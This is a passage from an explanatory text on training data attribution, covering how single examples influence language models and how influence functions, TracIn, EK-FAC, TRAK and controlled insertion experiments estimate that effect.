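# How individual examples influence language models in pretraining, instruction tuning and in-context learning

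## What it means for one example to influence a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers on an enormous body of text, and later tune it on a much smaller set of worked examples. Users can then steer it with examples of their own. The field of training data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour back to particular pieces of its training text. Its basic question, which goes back to *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), is how the model's predictions would differ if one training point had been missing. This is closer to a family of questions than a single one, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion in the field.

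### Tokens, loss and a training step

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a training text the model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary, and the loss at that position is

loss = −ln p(actual next token | tokens before it)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. The loss on a whole text is the average over its positions.

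The parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn the input into these probabilities. They start out random. In one training step the computer takes a batch of texts, works out their average loss L, and finds the gradient: the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Then it moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

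Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the move. (Real optimisers rescale the gradient first, which doesn't matter for now.)

So an example influences the model by contributing one term to an average. In the pretraining run in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training recipes for an experimental type of language model, each step used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. The run lasted 100,000 steps and repeated no data, so each sequence had a 1/512 share in a single step. Each sequence therefore had one exposure, the term for an occasion on which the model trains on an example. Although a sequence's share was tiny, every later step started from parameters that it had helped to change.

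### Where an example can act

Pretraining is the stage just described, in which a model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 150 billion of mid-training (a shorter last stretch on selected data) and 45 billion for everything after that. Pretraining therefore used about 130 times as many tokens as everything after mid-training.

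Instruction tuning continues the training on instructions paired with good answers. Developers commonly compute the loss only on the answer, as *Closing the Loop* did with its instruction data. The instruction then affects what the model learns to predict, but the model gets no training signal for predicting the instruction itself. In preference tuning, an example is instead a pair of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open model that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens and later tuned on such pairs. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, so the model learns from the comparison, and the rejected answer influences it too.

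Unlike examples in pretraining and instruction tuning, examples in a prompt influence a model without changing its parameters. For instance, a user might put two solved sums before a third for the model to solve. This is in-context learning, and each solved sum is a demonstration. The demonstrations stop having an effect once they are no longer in the prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field long concentrated on learning during training and now gives a growing role to learning during use.

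### Four questions that sound like one

"How much did this example matter?" has no answer until someone fills in the blanks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, name three of them: the behaviour B to be explained, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. The influence of example k on a query q (the test input and output under study) is then

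I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θ_k) − B(q; θ) ]

where θ is the actual model, θ_k the hypothetical one, and E an average over the randomness in training. Three interventions on the training data fit this formula directly. A demonstration needs a small adaptation, since there the text in front of the query changes and θ does not.

| Question | What changes | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| What if the example were missing? | It leaves the training set | The actual model and one trained again without it |
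| What if it counted slightly more? | Its weight in the loss goes from 1 to 1 + ε | The rate at which behaviour changes as ε leaves zero |
| What if the model trained on it once more? | It gets one extra exposure, at a stated moment | The model with and without that exposure |
| What if it stood in the prompt? | It goes in front of the query | The same model's output with and without it |

A toy model shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the model is a table of counts, and its training data contain the phrase "the colour of joy is" ten times, followed nine times by "yellow" and once by "vermilion". The table gives "vermilion" a probability of 0.1, which is a loss of 2.30.

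Removing the vermilion sentence drops the probability to zero, so the loss becomes infinite. Adding a second copy raises the probability to 2/11, which cuts the loss by 0.60. Giving the original sentence slightly more weight lowers the loss at a rate of 0.90 per unit of weight. That rate is exact for very small changes, but using it to predict larger ones gives a fall of 0.90 for a full extra copy, instead of 0.60, and a rise of 0.90 for removal, instead of an infinite rise. Putting the sentence in the prompt does not change the probability, because a table of counts ignores everything before the phrase it looks up. A real language model reads the whole prompt, so the same sentence could matter a great deal there.

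Removing one example at a time can also understate the influence of examples that repeat the same fact. Removing one of the nine yellow sentences raises the loss on "yellow" by about 0.01, yet the table predicts "yellow" only because of these nine. The individual effects add up to about 0.11, far less than the effect of removing all nine together. Such repetition is common in web text, where thousands of pages may state the same fact.

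Researchers use the rate because it is much easier to compute. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes slightly down-weighting an example as a continuous relaxation of removing it, meaning that a smooth change replaces a yes-or-no one. An influence function is a formula that uses this relaxation to estimate the effect of reweighting without retraining. It works well when the curve between the example being present and being absent is nearly straight.

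Li and colleagues distinguish two reasons why methods may rank the same examples differently. One method may estimate its target badly (approximation error), or the methods may have different targets (specification mismatch), which more precise estimates cannot fix. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also ask what happens if one whole mixture of data replaces another. They caution that an estimate of the effect of one such change does not justify making a different one.

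An example's influence also depends on when the model sees it. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, object that influence functions ignore when an example appeared, which makes them a poor fit for models trained in several stages. A page on basic arithmetic may be valuable early in training but redundant a trillion tokens later, while a proof in topology may become useful only later. Matlin and colleagues therefore separate what an example contributed in the past from what it would be worth in the next step of training; the documents that have influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones to show it again.

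### Helpful to what, harmful to what

Leaving one example out of millions generally has little effect on a model's overall behaviour, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. It may still matter for a particular input. This is one reason to define helpful and harmful examples relative to a specific query. An example is helpful if it improves the model on that query, usually by lowering the loss on the desired answer, and harmful if it makes the model worse on that query.

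The same text can be both. Chen Sun, Renat Aksitov and others at Google DeepMind trained models on odd little texts, one of which claims that "the feeling of joy is most often associated with the color vermilion". In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) they describe what came next. For a query that asks which colour the text linked with joy, the sentence is helpful: "vermilion" becomes more probable and its loss falls. But asked about the colour of polluted water, the model now answered that it is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". Probabilities over the next token sum to one, so whatever "vermilion" gains there, other words lose. If "brown" slipped from 0.5 to 0.4, to use invented figures, its loss would go up from 0.69 to 0.92. (One text does not mean one exposure, by the way: Sun and colleagues put each text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches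 of eight.)

Even calling an example "helpful" on the joy query depends on somebody having decided that "vermilion" is the answer they want, and an absolute label leaves out that decision. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the stages of learning with sample texts in which colours mark beneficial and detrimental fragments. Its pretraining samples are a definition of a language model and the HTML header of a pasta recipe. The colours work as a first picture, but whether a fragment is beneficial depends on what the model has to do. HTML is the right material for a model that has to write a web page, though it is clutter for one that has to explain what a language model is.

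*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reading of an influence score: a large absolute value means strong influence, a positive sign means that the example reinforces the behaviour, and a negative sign means that it works against it. A positive score doesn't mean that the example is beneficial, because the behaviour itself may be bad. For example, a document that makes a false answer more likely gets a positive score for that answer, even though it harms anyone who wants the truth.

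### Causing an answer and supporting it

Suppose a model says that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, and someone asks where that figure came from. They might want a source that confirms it, or the training text that made the model produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the first kind of source corroborative and the second contributive.

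An encyclopaedia page can corroborate the figure whether or not the model was trained on it. The page could be newer than the training data, and it would support the same answer from a different model equally well. A contributive source has to come from the training data, and the test is a comparison with a model trained without it. The source doesn't have to state the fact. A page of other moons' diameters, all in kilometres, might help the model produce the right form of answer, even if it contained nothing a fact-checker could cite. Attribution in this sense is about causes, and finding a matching sentence with a search engine doesn't show that the sentence contributed to the answer.

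Measures of influence also differ in what they count as a changed answer. If removing a document leads the model to say "3,475,000 meters" instead, the loss on the original wording may change considerably even though the meaning doesn't. A measure based on loss can therefore count that document as a contributor, while the measure Worledge and colleagues propose would not, because it is based on whether the new answer still supports the old claim. Their measure would count the document if the model instead answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", because the exact figure doesn't follow from that answer.

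### How small an example can be

So far "example" has mostly meant a document or a sentence. Deng and colleagues list the units in use, which range from single tokens, phrases and passages to whole training samples, groups of samples and entire domains, such as all code or all news. Training software also divides text into fixed-length sequences, which can split a long document.

The choice of unit matters because effects inside a unit can cancel. If a forum thread contains one correct explanation and three confident mistakes, their effects might offset each other and give the thread a score near zero. Token-level scores divide a document's influence among its tokens. They can do this because the loss on a document is an average over positions, and each position contributes its own part of the gradient. But each token is both a target that the model learns to predict and context for the tokens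 after it. Dropping a "not" from the list of targets leaves the rest of the sentence as it was, while deleting the word from the text changes what the model learns from the rest of the sentence. The influence of a token is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the influence of a document, and researchers should specify which change a score refers to.

### Why nobody computes the exact answer

The exact effect of removing an example is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it means training the model once with the example and once without, then comparing the results. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible, and it is far out of reach for language models. The model in *Closing the Loop* is small by commercial standards, yet its training run got through about 51 million sequences on 64 GPUs. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every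 sequence would take about 51 million more such runs. Even those would be too few, because training has random elements, such as the order of the data, that make two runs on identical data produce different models. A tiny effect therefore shows only in an average over many pairs of runs.

Demonstrations in a prompt are the exception. Deleting one and asking again costs a single extra query.

Researchers have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence for the training stages. They insert text whose content they control into the training data and test what the model learns from it. They remove whole groups of documents and retrain, usually at small scale. They estimate influence from a trained model's gradients, and check the estimates on models small enough to retrain or on data where they planted the cause. They also run selection trials, in which they train a model on examples chosen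 using a score and test whether the resulting model is better.

Estimating what data contributed to a past training run and testing a change to the data do not substitute for each other. According to Matlin and colleagues, an estimate of past contribution doesn't show that the data will be useful in a later run, and a data change can work even if the reason for trying it was wrong.

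## How influence is calculated from gradients

Most ways of estimating influence without retraining build on a calculation of how much a single training step on one example changes the model's loss on a query.

### One training step

Suppose the example is z and the gradient of its loss is g_z. The step moves the parameters by −η g_z. If the step is short, the loss on a query q changes by roughly this move times the slope of the query's own loss, g_q:

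change in query loss ≈ −η (g_q · g_z)

The dot product g_q · g_z multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on the query q if this sum is positive, but raises the query's loss if the sum is negative.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_z = (2, 1) and g_q = (1, −1). The dot product is 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1. The gradients have the same sign for the first parameter, which contributes 2, and opposite signs for the second, which contributes −1, so the total is positive. At a learning rate of 0.1, a training step on z lowers the query's loss by about 0.1, so z looks helpful.

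Even this result depends on the optimiser. Adam, for instance, rescales each entry of the gradient before updating the parameters. If rescaling made both entries of g_z equal to 1, the update would be −η (1, 1) and would not affect the query.

The ideal form of TracIn, a method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), defines the influence of a training example z on a query q as the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that trained on z. The influences of all the training examples add up to exactly the fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end.

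This only works if each step trains on a single example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because it would be far too slow. With a batch of examples, there is no obvious way to divide the actual change in loss among them. The dot product avoids this problem because a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. In a batch of b examples, each one contributes −η (g_q · g_z)/b to the estimated change in loss.

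Following every step would still mean replaying the whole run. Developers usually save the parameters at intervals, as checkpoints, and the practical version of TracIn uses only these:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ_i η_i g_q(θ_i) · g_z(θ_i)

Here θ_i is the parameter vector at checkpoint i, and η_i is the learning rate at that stage. The sum assumes that the model trained on each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints. That suits a small classifier that goes through its data many times, but not a pretraining run that uses each sequence only once. Garima and colleagues avoid this problem by also interpreting the score as an approximation of the effect z would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, TracIn measures the effect of extra exposures, so it makes sense even for text the model never trained on.

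Checkpoints saved after the loss has flattened out add little to the estimate, because their gradients are tiny. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint did. They recommend choosing checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

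### The influence function, step by step

The dot product predicts what happens immediately after a training step, but later training on the other examples may undo part of that change. The influence function accounts for this by comparing two fully trained models, one of which was trained with slightly more weight on z. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* derives it using only first-year calculus.

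Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Assume that R is smooth and shaped like a bowl, so that it has a single lowest point. At that point its gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂) = 0

Now give z some extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The lowest point moves to θ̂ + Δ, and the gradient of the new total is zero there:

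∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, Δ is small too. The gradient of R therefore changes by approximately H Δ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R. Since that gradient started at zero, it is now about H Δ. The other term is about ε g_z, because moving the point at which we measure z's gradient changes it only by a small amount, which ε makes smaller still. This leaves

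H Δ + ε g_z ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_z

To get from the parameters to the query, multiply the move by the slope of the query's loss:

change in query loss ≈ g_q · Δ ≈ −ε (g_q · H⁻¹ g_z)

The only addition to the single-step calculation is H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian. Each diagonal entry of the Hessian is the curvature along one parameter, which is how quickly the slope steepens as that parameter moves away from the minimum. The other entries describe how moving one parameter changes the slope along another. If these other entries are all zero, multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each entry of the gradient by the curvature along that parameter.

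Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the curvature is high, a small move would make the model much worse on the rest of the data, so extra weight on z can't shift the parameters far. Where it is low, the other examples hardly care, and z gets its way. (In practice the Hessian includes z's own loss as well, but one example in millions barely affects it.)

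From here on, the score of an example is

score(z, q) = g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

and a positive score means a helpful example: more weight on z lowers the query's loss. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is that the loss rises by score/n. Readers of the original papers need to watch the sign. Koh and Liang report the change in loss itself, so helpful examples come out negative. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*, scores for leaving an example out have the opposite sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also uses positive scores for examples whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction.

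### When the inverse Hessian changes the answer

Return to the model with two parameters, and suppose that its Hessian has 4 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss is steep along the first parameter and shallow along the second. Dividing g_z = (2, 1) by these curvatures gives (0.5, 2), and the score is

score = 1×0.5 + (−1)×2 = −1.5

The plain dot product was +1, so the same example now counts as harmful instead of helpful. The gradients have the same sign for the steep parameter, but the rest of the data keeps that parameter from moving much. They have opposite signs for the shallow parameter, which is free to move.

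Both numbers are correct, but the dot product describes the beginning of retraining and the influence function describes the end. Suppose we start at the old minimum, give z its extra weight, and train on the whole reweighted dataset with a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradients of z and q stay roughly constant, the query's loss is below its starting value for the first five steps, above it from the sixth, and eventually settles 1.5ε higher than where it started. At first both parameters move in proportion to z's gradient. Then the steep one reaches its new optimum and stops, while the shallow one keeps moving in the direction that raises the query's loss.

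Researchers usually add a constant λ, called damping, to every entry on the diagonal of the Hessian before they invert it. In this example the score becomes 2/(4 + λ) − 1/(0.5 + λ):

| λ | Steep parameter | Shallow parameter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −2.000 | −1.500 |
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.667 | −0.267 |
| 3 | 0.286 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.143 | −0.095 | +0.048 |

The score reaches zero at λ = 3 and is positive for larger values. When λ is very large, the curvatures hardly matter, and the score approaches the plain dot product divided by λ. Choosing λ therefore means choosing a point between "just after one step" and "after training has settled", and this can determine whether an example counts as helpful.

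### What breaks in a neural network

The derivation assumed that the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and that the model is at that point. Neural networks usually satisfy neither assumption. They have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well. Along some directions the loss is flat, so the curvature is zero and cannot be divided by. Along others the loss bends downwards, so the curvature is negative. If the shallow parameter had a curvature of −0.5 instead of 0.5, its contribution to the score would change from −2 to +2, even with the same gradients.

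Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang show that the formula can still be used in this case. They consider a single Newton step from the point where training stopped, which jumps to where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. Most of that jump continues the unfinished training and is the same whichever example gets the extra weight. The rest is approximately the influence function. The two parts can still be hard to separate in an actual retraining experiment.

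Damping makes the inverse usable if λ is large enough to outweigh any negative curvature. Deng and colleagues note that damping is equivalent to penalizing movement of the parameters away from their current values. They also say λ is hard to tune, because there is usually no correct answer to tune it against, and too small a value can make the estimates much worse.

So what does the damped formula estimate, if not the effect of retraining? Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three come from a difference in the question:

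- Retraining normally starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes changes around the finished ones (the warm-start gap).
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were (the proximity gap).
- A model that stopped early would have gone on changing with more training, whether or not z was in the data (the non-convergence gap).

The remaining two are approximation errors. The formula treats the true response as linear when it is curved, and the computer only approximates the inverse.

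Bae and colleagues measured the three gaps and two errors on small models by removing 20 random examples, one at a time. All five were small for logistic regression, a simple model whose loss really is bowl-shaped. In the neural networks, the gaps were larger than the errors. The non-convergence gap was the largest for a two-layer language model, which is a problem because language models are rarely trained to convergence.

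They then defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To find it, start from the finished parameters θ_s and look for the θ that minimises

(average mismatch with the old predictions) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they already were, instead of pushing them towards the true answers. When ε = 0, the trained model is therefore already the best solution, no matter how early its training stopped. The second term gives z its extra weight, and removing z reverses the sign in front of ε. The third term is the penalty that damping introduces. On five small image classifiers, influence estimates correlated with the PBRF at 0.81 to 0.99, and with retraining from scratch at −0.55 to 0.45.

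The calculation now estimates how a finished model would change if we nudged it to do better on z while disturbing everything else as little as possible, which is different from how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without z. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect such estimates to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation). If a document helped to trigger such a change early in training, its score on the finished model could be close to zero.

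For language models, Grosse and colleagues also replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G:

score(z, q) = g_q · (G + λI)⁻¹ g_z

Here I is the identity matrix. G combines how the model's outputs respond to each parameter with how the loss curves as the outputs change. It leaves out the curvature of the outputs themselves, so its own curvature is never negative. For a standard language model, each entry of G is also the average product of a pair of gradient entries, if the gradients are computed for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions rather than for the actual next tokens.

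### Making the inverse affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. But calculating the score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient. A computer can calculate this product once per query, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example.

Koh and Liang used an iterative method for this, later known as LiSSA. It computes an inverse as a sum. For example, the inverse of 0.5 is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which approaches 2. In general, 1/h equals 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² and so on, if h lies between 0 and 2. A larger curvature, such as 4, must be scaled down first. The same series works for matrices, and each new term only requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. But Grosse and colleagues note that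 accurate results often take thousands of terms, and the process must be repeated for every query.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the structure of the network instead. Each layer multiplies a list of M inputs by a table of weights to produce P outputs. For one token, the gradient for a weight is the input it multiplies times the error signal at the output it contributes to. Each entry of G is an average of products of two such gradients, so it involves two inputs and two error signals.

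K-FAC approximates G by ignoring interactions between layers and, within each layer, replacing the average of the product with the product of the averages, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block of G would have 16 trillion entries. K-FAC instead stores a 1,000 by 1,000 table and a 4,000 by 4,000 table, which have 17 million entries in total and can be inverted separately.

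EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. In the two-parameter example, the directions were the parameters themselves, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, but in a real layer each direction mixes many weights. The correction adds another 4 million numbers for the example layer above. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured curvature.

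The correction helps with text, where a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens and the contributions of neighbouring tokens may be related. Grosse and colleagues find the directions as if tokens were independent, but measure the curvatures with the gradients of whole sequences. They set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. Under that rule, λ in the two-parameter example would be 0.225 and the score would be −0.91, so z would still count as harmful.

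Researchers have to fit EK-FAC only once per model, and after that, computing the inverse step for a new query takes little computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), earlier work had applied influence functions to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion. To reach that size, they included only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token's internal representation separately. They treated all other parameters as fixed, including those in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The scores therefore leave out any influence that acts through those other parameters.

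Most of the computation then goes into the gradients of the training examples. Computing one for every sequence in the pretraining data would take as much computation as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to select the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, using a variant of the BM25 search formula, and score only those. This takes far less computation, but the filter discards any text that influences the answer without sharing the query's vocabulary.

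The other was to process many queries together. A training example's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so it can be calculated once for hundreds of queries if their gradients fit in memory. Compressing the query gradients made them fit and added very little error to the scores. For most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. This was a fraction of the pretraining data, so they may well have missed sequences with higher scores.

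### Compressing gradients

A different approach shrinks every gradient by multiplying it by a large table of random numbers, which turns a billion entries into, say, ten thousand. If every gradient is multiplied by the same table, and the table has the right scale, the dot products between the short versions equal the original ones on average. For a model with a billion parameters, the full gradients of the 51 million sequences in the *Closing the Loop* run would take up about 200 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The short versions would take up about 2,000 gigabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks.

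This adds noise to the dot products. With ten thousand entries, the typical error is about 1% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. An error of that size matters little when the gradients point in similar directions, but it can exceed the small dot products that most documents have with most queries.

Garima and colleagues suggested speeding up TracIn searches by using random projection to shorten the gradients. For each training example, a program joins the shortened gradients from all the checkpoints into one vector and stores it. Standard software can then find influential examples for a new query by searching for nearby vectors.

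TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a curvature correction, and Deng and colleagues class it as a variant of the influence function. It treats the trained network as a simpler, linear model whose inputs are the projected gradients. The linear model's curvature matrix has one row and one column for each entry in a projected gradient, so gradients with ten thousand entries give a matrix of 100 million numbers, which a computer can invert directly. TRAK also averages its scores over several separately trained models to reduce the effect of random variation between training runs. This is feasible for small models, but few people can afford to repeat a large pretraining run for attribution.

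TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues (2025), also uses compressed gradients. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it replaces the Hessian with a gradient correlation matrix, which contains the average product of each pair of gradient entries. Fitting this matrix takes one pass over the training gradients. The matrix resembles G, but it uses gradients for the actual text rather than for tokens sampled from the model. Grosse and colleagues caution that the actual-text version has less favourable properties as a measure of curvature.

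TrackStar's correlation matrix also includes the gradients of the queries. If every query has the form "The capital of X is", the gradients share a large component that comes from this wording, and dividing by the matrix shrinks that component. The resulting gradients depend more on which country the query is about.

TrackStar then rescales each corrected gradient to length one. Without this step, examples with very long gradients, often ones the model predicts badly, would get large scores for many unrelated queries. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that such outliers lead to overestimated influence. Garima and colleagues had the same problem and removed misclassified examples from some of their lists by hand.

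In the two-parameter example, rescaling with the same curvatures as before turns the score of −1.5 into −0.58. If z's gradient were ten times as long, the ordinary score would be −15, but the rescaled one would still be −0.58. Rescaling therefore makes rankings less vulnerable to outliers, but the score no longer corresponds to a predicted change in loss. An example that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a very short gradient, so another training step on it would barely change the model, yet after rescaling it counts as much as any other example. This may be useful for finding documents related to a query, but it is a poor basis for predicting what would happen without them.

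These components can be combined. Sindlinger and colleagues apply K-FAC to compressed gradients and rescale the results in the same way. They leave out the eigenvalue correction because it requires another pass over the training data and did not clearly help in their experiments.

### Following the whole run

The methods so far use one finished model or a handful of checkpoints. The most direct alternative is unrolling, which calculates how a small change in one example's weight would pass through every update of the training run to the final parameters. It doesn't require the loss to be bowl-shaped or training to have reached a minimum, and it accounts for when the example appeared.

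*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* proposes a computationally practical approximation called SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvatures as constant within each one. After K steps at learning rate η, extra weight on z has moved a parameter with curvature h by a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^K of the distance that the influence function predicts. In the two-parameter example, after five steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the fraction is 92% for the steep parameter and 23% for the shallow one, so the example still counts as slightly helpful.

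Training on later segments that don't contain the example gradually undoes these moves, again faster where the curvature is high. SOURCE can therefore account for a document that appeared only in pretraining, before a separate instruction-tuning stage. But it needs checkpoints and a curvature estimate from every segment, so the computation required grows with the number of segments.

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, works backwards through each step of the actual training run instead of using segments. With the starting parameters and data order fixed, it computes the exact rate at which the final behaviour changes with each example's weight. Using that rate to predict the effect of removing an example completely is still an approximation, and the result applies only to that particular run. One backward pass scores all the training examples for a single query, so a hundred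 queries need a hundred passes through training. Sindlinger and colleagues consider both SOURCE and MAGIC promising for estimating the leave-one-out effect, but exclude them from their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries.

### Averaging over nearby models

Bayesian influence functions also remove the inverse Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single trained model with a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that favours those with a low training loss. In the local version, the distribution stays near the trained model. The influence of z is how fast the average behaviour under this distribution changes as z gets more weight.

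This rate has a simple form. If the probability of a setting θ is proportional to exp(−total training loss), then giving z more weight lowers the average loss on q at a rate equal to the covariance between the two losses:

score(z, q) = Cov[L(q, θ), L(z, θ)]

z is helpful for q if the losses on z and q rise and fall together across a sample of slightly different models.

The two-parameter example gives the same answer as before. Near the minimum, z's loss varies like 2θ₁ + θ₂ and the query's like θ₁ − θ₂. The sampled models spread out more where the curvature is low. Ignoring a common factor for dataset size, the variance is 1/4 along the steep parameter and 2 along the shallow one. The covariance is therefore 2×(1/4) − 2 = −1.5, which is the undamped influence score. In a real network, where the loss isn't a neat bowl, the two methods can disagree, and the sampled version is well defined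 even where the Hessian has no inverse.

Sampling requires generating many nearby models and evaluating every candidate example on each of them, and a weak relationship between two losses takes many samples to detect. Researchers also have to choose how far the samples may stray from the trained model, which has much the same effect as choosing λ. Kreer and colleagues describe how to choose such settings as an open problem. They report that the method currently scales to about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

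## Experiments that add known text to the training data

Influence estimates start with a trained model and infer how training examples affected it. Researchers can also measure a text's effect by adding it to one model's training data, leaving it out of another's, and comparing the two models.

### Why chance should pick the texts

If a model can recite a sentence that appeared fifty times in its training data but not one that appeared once, repetition may be the reason. But the first sentence may also be easier to predict, because people tend to repeat short, simple sentences. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) note in *Hubble* that it is hard to separate these two explanations by studying finished models.

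Choosing at random which texts to add solves this problem, because the added texts and those left out are then alike on average in every other respect, including ones nobody thought to check. The comparison needs no Hessian or damping constant and doesn't assume that the loss is convex. It needs many texts, however, because small groups can differ by chance.

### What one exposure does

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran this experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) had pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens and then mid-trained it on 50 billion. AI2 also released the checkpoint between the two stages and enough detail to reconstruct the data order, so Banaei and colleagues had to train only one new model. They started from that checkpoint and used the same mid-training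 data in the same order, but replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million 4,096-token chunks. AI2's own run served as the control, or "twin".

The new texts came mainly from arXiv (a repository of research papers), Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Banaei and colleagues grouped the candidates by source and length, sorted them by how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired neighbours. They then randomly chose one document from each of the 7,814 pairs to add to the training data and left the other out.

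A document's gain is the amount by which its average log-probability per token is higher under the new model than under the twin. The effect of insertion is then

effect = gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner

The main result uses 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared only once. To make sure these documents were new to the model, Banaei and colleagues searched all the earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more.

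The average effect was +0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), where nats are the units of a loss that uses the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. An effect of 0.0221 multiplies perplexity by e^(−0.0221) = 0.978, so a perplexity of 10 falls to 9.78. A document that typically had a 1/512 share in one of 23,852 updates therefore lowered perplexity by an average of 2.2%.

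The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of the pairs. But the effect varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so it doesn't reliably show whether a single document was inserted. Banaei and colleagues tried to identify the inserted documents by comparing the new model with the twin. Using one cut-off for all sources, set to wrongly flag 1% of the held-out documents, they identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. But combining thirteen matched pairs was enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data.

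### Documents that nobody inserted

The new model predicted the held-out partners better than the twin did, although neither model had trained on them. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, almost twice the 0.0232 that an arXiv paper gained from its own insertion. Most of an inserted paper's total gain would therefore have occurred even if that paper had been left out.

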